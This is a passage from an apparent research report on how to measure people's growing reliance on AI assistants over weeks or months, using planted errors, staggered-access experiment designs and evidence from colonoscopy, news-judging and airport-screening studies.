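A trend within one session is a poor predictor of later acceptance. If acceptance in the rental experiment falls from 58% on the first error to 30% on the fifth, extending the trend on the log-odds scale gives an implausible acceptance rate of about 0.5% by the twentieth. If acceptance rises from 30% to 58% instead, the same calculation gives about 99%, which is also implausible.

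Some causes of the trend end with the session, since fatigue lifts overnight and people who suspect a trick in a laboratory may not suspect one at work. Wariness from meeting five errors in 20 answers may also fade over the next several hundred answers if nearly all of them are right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the five conversations lasted an average of 1.2 minutes each, or about six minutes in total. The researchers warn that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have substantially different effects.

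Other influences take longer than a single session to appear. People find out late that an answer was wrong, hear about a colleague's bad experience, or settle into using the assistant for some tasks and not others. Measuring the habituation effect, which is the change that comes from having used an aid before, requires comparing experienced users with first-time users on the same date.

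## Repeating the measurement over weeks or months

A session baseline, the score from a first session, can't predict how acceptance will change over three months, but it makes a longer study much easier to plan. In the invented rental-contract experiment, the experimenter has a starting level (an acceptance rate of 42% and an accuracy loss of 21 points) and a set of questions she has already tested on people with and without the assistant.

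The first session also shows how much individual scores vary, which determines how many people the longer study needs. Suppose the participants' acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. With five planted errors each, chance alone would produce about 22, so real differences between people have a standard deviation of about 16 (√(27² − 22²)). If she plants only two errors in each later session, chance plays a larger part and the standard deviation rises to about 38. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, she needs

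people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

For a difference of 12 points, that is about 160 people per group with two planted errors each, or about 80 with five.

### Four effects of an aid

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects by comparing people with different histories on the same date. Suppose a longer rental study produces these invented results at week 12, on the questions with planted errors:

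| Before week 12 | At week 12 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | Without it | 70% |
| Never had the assistant | With it | 50% |
| Always had the assistant | With it | 38% |
| Always had the assistant | Without it | 64% |

People without the assistant see no recommendation, so for them these are ordinary questions.

In the formulas below, Y is the average outcome on a given date. The digits in brackets show whether people have the aid on each date (1 if they do, 0 if they don't), ending with the date of the measurement.

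| Effect | Formula | Rental study at week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Y(0…0, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) | 50 − 70 = −20 points |
| Habituation | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 1) | 38 − 50 = −12 points |
| Global | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) | 38 − 70 = −32 points |
| Skilling | Y(1…1, 0) − Y(0…0, 0) | 64 − 70 = −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In a first session nobody has used the aid before, so the habituation effect is zero by definition. A baseline from that session therefore measures only the immediate effect and can't predict the trend.

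Testing the same people again at week 12 doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the assistant's errors cost people 21 points at the start and 32 points at week 12, so the loss has grown by 11. Wang and Baiocchi split such a change into two parts:

change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

Here the immediate effect has gone from −21 to −20, and the habituation effect is −12. But if first-time users at week 12 had scored 40% instead of 50%, the immediate effect would be −30 and the habituation effect only −2. Most of the extra loss would then have some other cause, such as news coverage that made everyone trust AI more. Without first-time users at week 12, the experimenter couldn't distinguish the two cases.

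Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) ran into the same difficulty when they studied how people get used to search advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they report that seasons and other changes to the search page could hide the slow changes in users' habits, and that correcting for this with a statistical model was practically impossible. So every day they showed the new version of the page to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one, and compared them with people who had seen the new version for weeks. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Clicking on an advertisement differs from accepting advice, but if reliance on an assistant follows a similar curve, extending a straight line from the first few weeks will overestimate the later change.

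### Interpreting the effects

Which remedy to try depends on whether each effect is positive or negative. If an aid does harm at first but the habituation effect is positive, people are learning to use it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend training them before they use it on real decisions. If an aid helps at first and the benefit then shrinks, people may be following it too readily or may have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

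An experimenter can answer part of that question by planting errors, then calculating the habituation effect separately for right and wrong recommendations. If experienced users do worse than first-time users when the assistant is wrong and better when it is right, they are accepting more of its recommendations of both kinds. If they do worse when it is right, they are probably ignoring the assistant.

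An assistant can still improve accuracy overall when its global effect on planted errors is −32 points. In the first session, correct recommendations raised accuracy by 15 points, from 75% to 90%. If that gain lasts and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary use, people with the assistant will be about 14 points more accurate on average than people without it (0.98 × 15 − 0.02 × 32).

The skilling effect of −6 points, usually called deskilling, has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have forgotten how to read a rental contract, or they may still know how but have lost the habit of making the effort. Testing them again a few weeks after they lose the assistant would help distinguish the two explanations, since the habit probably returns faster than forgotten knowledge. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues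 that existing long studies mostly examine whether people rely on AI appropriately and neglect whether they can still reason without it.

### The stepped double wedge

The experimenter has to randomly assign people to different histories of access to the assistant, because the same person can't spend the same 12 weeks both with and without it. If she is interested only in week 12, she needs four groups: one that never gets the assistant, one that first gets it at week 12, one that has it throughout, and one that has it only until week 12.

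Wang and Baiocchi's design, the stepped double wedge, extends this to any number of dates. At each date after the first, one new group gets the aid and another group loses it. Their formula for the group sizes would divide 1,000 people over five dates like this:

| Group | People | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the aid | 148 | – | – | – | – | – |
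| Starts at date 5 | 121 | – | – | – | – | Aid |
| Starts at date 4 | 106 | – | – | – | Aid | Aid |
| Starts at date 3 | 100 | – | – | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Starts at date 2 | 97 | – | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Always has the aid | 124 | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Stops at date 5 | 88 | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid | – |
| Stops at date 4 | 76 | Aid | Aid | Aid | – | – |
| Stops at date 3 | 71 | Aid | Aid | – | – | – |
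| Stops at date 2 | 69 | Aid | – | – | – | – |

To estimate the effects at date 3, the experimenter groups people by their history with the aid so far. The 375 people who have never had it (148 + 106 + 121) include those who will start at dates 4 and 5, because their experience so far is the same as that of people who never will. Another 288 have had it at every date (124 + 76 + 88), 100 have just received it and 71 have just lost it. Each effect is the difference between two groups' average scores: immediate (just received minus never had), habituation (always had minus just received), global (always had minus never had) and skilling (just lost minus never had).

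The formula for the group sizes is "minimax", meaning that it minimizes the total error of the estimates in the worst case. It extends a design from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), in which people start the treatment at different times but none of them stop. Groups used in more comparisons get more people. With only two dates, for instance, the people who never have the aid are used to estimate three of the four effects, and those who stop are used to estimate only one. For 640 people, the formula assigns 199 to never having the assistant, 163 to starting at week 12, 163 to having it throughout and 115 to stopping. These groups are large enough to detect the 12-point habituation effect in the rental study.

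A 6-point skilling effect is harder to detect because, with only two questions per person, its standard error would be about 4 points. But people without the assistant can't encounter a planted error, so the experimenter can compare them on all 20 questions, which roughly halves the standard error.

With staggered starts and stops, only 272 of the 1,000 people contribute to the estimate of the global effect at date 5, whereas all 1,000 would in an ordinary trial that gives half of them the aid throughout. The ordinary trial is better for an experimenter who wants only the global effect. The staggered design is worthwhile if she has enough people and wants to know where the effect comes from.

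### Switching the aid on and off within a person

A cheaper design gives each person the aid on a random selection of cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to detain people before trial and saw a computer's risk score only in even-numbered cases. The usual analysis compares these with the odd-numbered cases and assumes that seeing the score in one case has no effect on the next.

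Raji and Liu argue that this assumption is doubtful because people try to be consistent. A judge who gets the score in only half of the cases may ignore it in all of them. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the score in half of the cases will find almost no effect, even though the judge would follow it every time if it always appeared. In their other models, judges respond less to the score after too many "high risk" warnings or after seeing it proved wrong.

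Wang and Baiocchi calculated how large the resulting bias could be. Suppose that constant use of an aid would eventually make people 20 points more likely to follow it. If the aid appears in a random half of the cases, people in Wang and Baiocchi's model develop only half of the habit, and the experiment shows a rise of 10 points. On planted errors, it would therefore understate the harm from long use. For accuracy over all cases, the long-run bias is

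bias = −(1 − *p*) × (2*a* − 1) × *b*

where *p* is the share of cases with the aid, *a* is the aid's accuracy and *b* is the rise in people's chance of following it. With *p* at 50%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20 points, the experiment understates the aid's benefit by 8 points. More habit means more benefit here because the model assumes that people become equally ready to follow right and wrong advice, and most of the advice is right.

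If people instead tire of an aid's mistakes and start to ignore it, the bias is in the opposite direction. People who see the aid in only half of the cases see fewer of its mistakes, so the experiment overestimates how useful the aid would be in constant use.

These are calculations from simple models, and there is less evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The researchers who ran the Wisconsin experiment tested whether the score in one case affected later decisions and found no sign of it, though they said their test may have been too weak. Switching the aid case by case also gives more precise estimates, because it compares the same person's decisions with and without the aid. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the stepped double wedge needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching when the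 habit was strong (a 20-point rise), and more than about 3,700 when it was weak (5 points). But an experimenter who switches the aid case by case can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assuming a particular model of how people change.

### How rarely researchers look for change

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials from January 2023 to June 2026 that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each.

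The 18.6% figure is approximate. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, found, screened and classified the papers, and one person then checked its work. She corrected 36 of its classifications on this question, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". A second reader might have changed some more, but hardly enough to alter the conclusion that most trials don't address the issue. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that most studies of appropriate reliance score each interaction separately and report little about how reliance develops.

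Even a study with several sessions may not isolate habituation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants reported taking more of its advice as the days went on, whether or not it adapted to them personally, but the study had no first-time users on the fifth day to compare them with. The researchers also tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions from an AI, which are close to planted errors. They ran this test only after the last session, so it can show differences between versions of the chatbot but not whether overreliance changed over time.

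### Preparing the sessions

The experimenter can't use the same 20 questions every time, because people would remember them. She needs a separate, equally difficult set for each date. To match the sets, she tests every question on people working without the AI, as she did for the first session. She then gives each set the same average accuracy among those people and a similar mix of obvious and subtle errors.

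Matching the question sets for difficulty is never perfect, so the researcher should also rotate them. With five dates and five sets, a fifth of the people in each group take the sets in the order 1-2-3-4-5, another fifth in the order 2-3-4-5-1, and so on. Each set then appears equally often on each date, so the researcher won't mistake a difficult set for a change in behaviour. If every question has both a right and a wrong recommendation, she can rotate the planted errors the same way.

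Each session should contain few planted errors, perhaps two among 20 questions, because participants see more errors with every session and could become unusually wary. With fewer errors per session, the experimenter needs more participants to measure the acceptance rate with the same precision.

She should also include a few questions without the assistant in every session, preferably before the aided ones so the session's advice can't influence them. If people's accuracy on planted errors falls while their unaided accuracy stays the same, they are deferring more. If both fall by the same amount, they may be losing knowledge or interest instead. She should keep the number of unaided questions small, because regular practice without the assistant might preserve the skill whose loss she is trying to measure.

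Finally, each date needs a different group that receives the assistant for the first time. This group should have taken all the earlier sessions without the assistant. Otherwise, the experimenter will mistake the effects of experience with the test for the effects of experience with the assistant.

### Practice

People get better at tests by taking them. In *Practice effects in healthy adults*, Bartels, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2010) gave 36 people a set of 25 cognitive tests up to seven times over a year. Scores rose on 17 of the tests during the first three months, with the largest gains usually between the first two sessions. After that, scores on 23 of the tests stayed about the same.

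New questions prevent people from reusing remembered answers, but people can still learn how to take the test. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* notes that scores rise even when people get a different version of equal difficulty, and cites an analysis in which scores levelled off at about the third attempt. In *Feasibility of Digital Memory Assessments in an Unsupervised and Remote Study Setting*, people took weekly memory tests for up to 12 weeks without seeing any item twice, and improved little or not at all. The researchers suggest that a few extra tests at the start would remove most of the remaining gain.

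Participants in the rental study will probably get faster at finding clauses. Checking would then take less time, which could lead them to accept fewer planted errors even if they trust the assistant as much as before. Much of this improvement should happen before the first measurement if participants do one or two practice sessions without the assistant. The group that never gets the assistant shows how much people still improve with practice, and comparing groups on the same date removes most of that effect.

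### Dropout

Acceptance can appear to rise because careful people leave. Suppose half of the 200 rental participants accept 60% of planted errors and the other, more careful half accept 24%, for an average of 42%. If 40 of the careful participants quit because they find the assistant useless, the average among those who remain is 46.5%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists this survivorship bias among the main hazards of long experiments on websites.

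Dropout need not be severe. Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of the 1,107 people who began their study, with no reliable difference between versions of the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which asked people to have 12 conversations over three weeks, 15.7% of those assigned to an AI dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one. The paper reports no significant difference between conditions, but its statistics fit a comparison of only the three AI conditions. The people without an AI had less to do, which may be why a larger share of them finished.

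An experimenter should report dropout separately for every group and compare the first-session scores of people who left and people who stayed. She should plot trends using only people who completed every session, so that the same people contribute to every point. This keeps changes in membership from looking like changes in behaviour, but those who stay may still be unusual. If the groups lose different kinds of people, comparing them is no longer fair, and she can only calculate how much the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

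### Regression to the mean

Extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time because they are partly due to luck. Even if all 200 rental participants were equally careful, about 21 would accept at least four of the five errors in the first session by chance. These 21 people would accept an average of about 83% of the errors in that session and 42% in the next. If they took a training course between the sessions, their acceptance rate would halve even if the course taught them nothing.

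To find out whether the course works, she should send a random half of the high scorers to it and compare them with the other half. If she can't, she can use results from untrained people to predict each trained person's second score from the first, then check whether trained people do better than predicted. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* (Murray, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021) describes this method for judging whether patients' memories are getting worse.

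### Learning to expect errors

Even if each session contains few planted errors, participants may eventually expect them and accept fewer than they would in ordinary use.

The experimenter can measure how earlier planted errors affect later acceptance by showing some people none until the end. This group uses the assistant for 12 weeks and takes the same sessions as the others, but sees only correct recommendations in those sessions until week 12. If the group accepts 55% of the planted errors at week 12, and people who saw errors in every session accept 40%, the earlier errors have lowered acceptance by 15 points (invented figures again). The 55% is then the better guide to how often people accept errors outside the study.

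### New versions and other assistants

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the aid stays the same throughout the study, but companies often update chatbots, and a new version may make fewer mistakes or defend them more persuasively. In the test sessions, the experimenter can avoid this by showing stored recommendations instead of live ones. She can't control updates to the assistant that people use between sessions, so she should record which version they had and when.

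If the assistant is updated at week 8, a difference between week 1 and week 12 could come from the update, habituation or both. Comparing experienced users with first-time users at week 12 is safer because both groups have the new version, but the experienced users formed some of their habits with the old one. The planted errors may also go out of date. A participant who knows that the assistant stopped overlooking later clauses months ago has reason to trust it on that point. The experimenter can keep some of the original errors for comparison and add some that the current version makes.

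Some chatbots also remember their users, so someone who has used one for 12 weeks may get different answers than a newcomer would. The measured habituation effect will then include changes in the chatbot as well as in the person. Turning off the memory during test sessions would separate the two.

Over several months, people in the "never aided" group may well use another assistant, which would make the effects look smaller than they are. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their other use of AI and found that adjusting for it did not change the results. Participants who work together can also influence each other, for instance when one warns the rest about a mistake. Where that is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole clinics or offices instead of individuals, which requires many more people.

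### Tracking groups and individuals

A manager might want to know whether a particular employee has become too dependent on an AI assistant. Two sessions with five planted errors each are too few to tell. Each score has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the change between them has a standard error of √(22² + 22²), or about 31 points.

Murray and colleagues describe the reliable change index, the usual test for whether one person has changed. It divides the change by its standard error, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction is larger than chance would normally produce. Here, with five planted errors per session, the change has to exceed about 61 points. An employee who accepts one error in January and four in April has changed by 60 points, just short of the threshold. With two planted errors per session, the threshold is about 97 points, so the employee would have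 to go from accepting neither error to accepting both, or the reverse.

The same calculation gives a much smaller standard error for a group. For the average change among 200 people, the standard error due to chance is about 2 points (31 ÷ √200), although differences in how people change and in how convincing the planted errors are will add to it. The experimenter can therefore track groups but not individuals. Hohnhold and colleagues, who had far more data from Google's users, also measured learning only for whole groups.

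### Following conversations over time

Wang and Baiocchi's method suits an aid that gives one recommendation per decision, and they consider most language models outside its scope. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measures for people's conversations with chatbots.

One proposal is to measure reliance at each turn instead of scoring only the final answer. A researcher could use the transcript to estimate how much each reply influenced the person's next step, and what share of the chatbot's suggestions the person adopted as the session went on. This could show, for example, that a suggestion in the first few minutes shaped every later decision. For writing tasks, a researcher could also compare the meaning of each sentence and paragraph with the chatbot's text, since people may reword an argument they took from it.

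Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to track what happens to people after they rely on a chatbot. The result is clear immediately for a factual question, but the consequences of career advice may take weeks to appear. They define overreliance as relying on the chatbot and not getting the outcome one wanted. This extends the concept to questions without an answer key, but it judges reliance by its outcome, which Fok and Weld criticise.

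Their other suggestions are easier to combine with planted errors. Researchers can record how often people open the chatbot's sources or ask follow-up questions, and plot how often people rely on its answers against how often those answers are correct. In the rental study, the experimenter could record the share of recommendations for which people open the contract. If that share fell between the first session and week 12 among people who have the assistant throughout, it would be an early sign of growing overreliance, even if two planted errors per session are too few to show it. She would still need to compare them with the first-time users at week 12, because people who have never had the assistant may also get bored with opening the contract.

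Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the AI replace one's own thinking and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone who uses a chatbot for every letter but checks each one carefully may accept no errors and still lose the ability to write without it. Planted errors would not reveal that loss, but the unaided questions and the groups whose assistant is taken away might. Ibrahim and colleagues have not tested their measures, so nobody yet knows how well a trend in a chat log predicts how often people accept planted errors.

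## What longer studies and live workplaces have shown

Using an AI system for weeks or months could harm people's work in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. They might accept more of its errors while they have it (the habituation effect), or do worse when they lose it (the skilling effect).

Planted errors measure the first kind of harm, but the best-known recent studies measured the second. In two of those studies, the researchers made the AI always correct, so participants had no errors to accept.

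### Minutes after losing the AI

The clearest evidence that losing access to an AI can hurt people's work comes from experiments of about 15 minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. They gave randomly chosen participants a sidebar with GPT-5, which had the correct solution to every problem in advance. After about ten minutes they removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

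| Experiment | People analysed | Right answers: had AI / never had it | Skipped problems: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Grace Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. This excluded 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The researchers acknowledge this flaw. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipped problems also shrank, and could be due to chance.

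Some of the remaining gap may come from practice. People without the AI had worked through 11 fraction problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, so they may have improved while the others did not. How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task.

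Nobody lost money by giving a wrong answer or skipping a problem, so people who had just lost a tool that did the work for them had little reason to try. The test also came immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### Over a month

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people at the start of a four-week study, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, judged them again, and judged four new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

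The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper's abstract gives these percentage-point changes as 21% and 15.3%.

The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because their last conversation with the chatbot was two weeks earlier. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall after the conversations reflects dependence or tiredness that mostly wears off between sessions. That is plausible, but the confidence interval for the smaller fall includes drops of up to 15.3 points, so the two falls may not really differ.

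Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom could explain the decline as well as the AI could. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, rather than readier to call everything real, which would have raised their accuracy on real items. But a more convincing set of fakes in week 4 would produce the same pattern.

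The 15-point fall is measured from a week 0 score that also came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the fall as a comparison with "before the study started". The article also reports that a fifth of participants were "Dependency Developers", who gradually let the AI do the work. This label is weak evidence, because the paper quotes the same participant's answers as an example of both that group and the "Growing Skeptics".

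The month-long study can't show whether people came to accept more errors, because the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong. When participants started with a wrong answer, the chatbot changed their minds in 81% of conversations. A chatbot that was wrong might have persuaded many of them too, as the AI adviser did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants also used more phrases of agreement as the weeks went on, but agreeing with a chatbot that is right isn't overreliance.

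### In hospitals

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel increasingly use software that draws a box around anything suspicious in the video. The most important growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to this share when doctors who regularly used the software worked without it.

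*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study at four Polish centres that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Both figures therefore come from work without AI. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) mistakenly describes the 28.4% as the rate with the software, which makes the result look like the expected effect of taking away a useful tool. The original study also didn't test whether doctors miss growths that the software fails to mark.

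The comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients, could have caused the fall. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which both strongly affect the chance of finding an adenoma. But this adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences or for busier doctors. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors with less time for each patient might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

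Romańczyk told Rogelberg that doctors may have become used to looking for the software's green box, but his team hadn't expected the result and collected no data on its cause. According to a media release on Scimex, the researchers also stress the limits of an observational study.

A later trial in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

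| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of that benefit to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, they found neither group reliably better or worse in the third phase than in the first. The inexperienced doctors' results are a weak test of deskilling because their phases stretched over about two years, and ordinary practice in that time could have made up for any loss. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

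The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are a fairer comparison with the Polish doctors. After losing the AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true fall of about two to five percentage points would fit both studies, as far as their different outcomes can be compared. If there is a loss of skill, it is probably smaller than the six points that made the headlines. The Norwegian trial had no control group either, and didn't record whether doctors overlooked polyps that the software missed.

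### Acceptance over months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month study of how people check AI answers, but it may not show whether they accept more errors over time. Students and staff at a German institute answered a questionnaire and solved four maths problems in three rounds. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, though part of the rise may come from changes in who took part. There were 21 participants in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, with some joining and others leaving in between.

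The paper also reports that accuracy declined from 95.2% to 47.8%, which is the difference between the easiest problem and the hardest, not a change over the six months. The percentages for the three easier problems are consistent with 21 answers each and the last with 23, so the same people may not have attempted all four. Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and the study had no control group, so it doesn't measure acceptance of errors or loss of skill. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future research should test whether people can find mistakes in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

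No published study seems to have done this repeatedly with the same AI users over several weeks. Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar test only once, at the end of their five-day study, and the monitoring experiments with several sessions used older kinds of automation. Some of the 51 trials of repeated use that Wang and Baiocchi found may contain enough natural AI errors for someone to reanalyse them this way. Nobody yet knows whether months of using a chatbot make people more careless about its errors or better at spotting them.

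### Fake threats in real luggage

People can also be tested during their ordinary work instead of in repeated test sessions. Airports have done this for over twenty years with threat image projection, a program in the X-ray machine that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images it will alter. If she reports the threat, the machine displays a message that it was artificial, and she checks the image again without it. If she lets the bag through, the machine displays a message that she missed a threat.

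The program records the share of artificial threats each screener finds. Supervisors also need to check false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. The score measures how well a screener searches images without help, so it is closer to an unaided baseline than to an acceptance rate.

Most screeners will never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The program's artificial threats make targets more common, which should help screeners notice real ones, but the score then overestimates how well they would do without the program. The score will also be too high if the added pictures look slightly wrong or if screeners start to recognise them. Because each screener sees only a few artificial threats per shift, it takes a long time to get a reliable individual score.

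### Planting errors in live AI output

A similar program for an AI assistant would alter a few of its answers before workers saw them and record which ones they corrected. Suppose the assistant in the invented rental example helps 200 advisers at a tenants' advice service, and each adviser answers 50 questions a week. Altering 1% of the assistant's answers would produce 100 planted errors a week. The weekly acceptance rate would then have a standard error of about 5 points, before allowing for differences between the errors. Each adviser would see only about six planted errors in 12 weeks, so an individual score would have a standard error of about 20 points.

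The service would need to know the right answer to a question before altering the assistant's answer. A projected gun is always a threat, but in live work nobody may have checked the assistant's answer yet, and altering a wrong answer could correct it. Either a lawyer would have to check the answers beforehand, or the service could put closed cases back in the queue as if they were new.

An adviser's response is also harder to record than a screener's button press. The adviser may rewrite half of the assistant's letter, ask a colleague or ring the tenant, so the service would have to check whether the false statement was still in whatever the adviser finally sent or said.

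The greatest danger is that a planted error will reach a tenant. A screener who misses an artificial gun lets through a harmless bag, but an adviser who accepts a planted error will give someone wrong advice unless the software stops it. If advisers accept 42% of the 100 errors planted each week, the software has to stop 42 wrong answers a week. Even if it stops 99% of them, about 22 a year will reach tenants. It also can't stop an adviser from repeating the false rule on the phone, or from remembering it and applying it to the next tenant.

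Planting errors in closed or invented cases is much safer than planting them in live ones, because no one is waiting for the answer. Hospitals should use only these cases, since a wrong dose could kill someone. The cases must look real enough that staff can't recognise them, and the system must keep them out of real records and stop anyone from acting on them. Workers also need to learn the right answer before they can use the false one in a real case.

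These quick corrections make the results less informative about ordinary work, because people who learn about an AI's errors may become warier of it, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Planting errors also makes the assistant look less accurate than it is. If it is normally wrong 2% of the time, altering 1% of its answers raises the error rate advisers see to about 3%. The programme would therefore measure how people behave when someone regularly tests and corrects them, which may well be better than how they behaved before. An employer might want to plant errors for that improvement alone, but a researcher studying untested users would need a comparison group that rarely or never saw planted errors.

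Researchers could avoid planting errors by waiting until the assistant's own errors are discovered and then checking whether staff had accepted them. This adds no risk, but it probably underestimates acceptance, because an error that everyone accepts may never be discovered, whereas one that an adviser catches leaves a correction in the file.

### Signs of overreliance in the logs

Experimenters can still record what people do with the AI's answers between test sessions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for behaviour that goes with accepting errors. In a single session of about an hour and a half, 77 people ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had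 instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes, such as giving false ticket prices, and to defend them if anyone objected.

For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of false statements that ended up in the person's final answer. For the survival task, it was based on how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, key press, copy and paste. Software then cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers examined the groups with especially high or low overreliance scores.

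| Behaviour | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | Trip | High |
| One to three copy-and-pastes a minute, sometimes followed by edits | Trip | Low |
| Reading the task carefully at the start | Article, trip | Low |
| Returning to the chatbot for every item | Survival | High |
| Reading the chatbot's reply, then ranking the items alone | Survival | Low |
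| Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting a long passage | Article | High |
| Making small edits at precise places in the text | Article | Low |
| Pausing, then writing and rewriting a question to the chatbot | Survival | High |

The last row is the most surprising, because pausing to question the chatbot looks careful. Some of these people doubted the chatbot's answer but asked the chatbot itself about it, and one said it had convinced him. Researchers who counted follow-up questions as checking would have misclassified them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording such questions, but researchers also need to see whether people consulted any other source.

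The evidence for several of these signs is limited. Only nine people showed the pausing pattern, and only seven were in the high-overreliance group that kept returning to the chatbot. Most signs appeared in just one task. Chang Liu and colleagues note that time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

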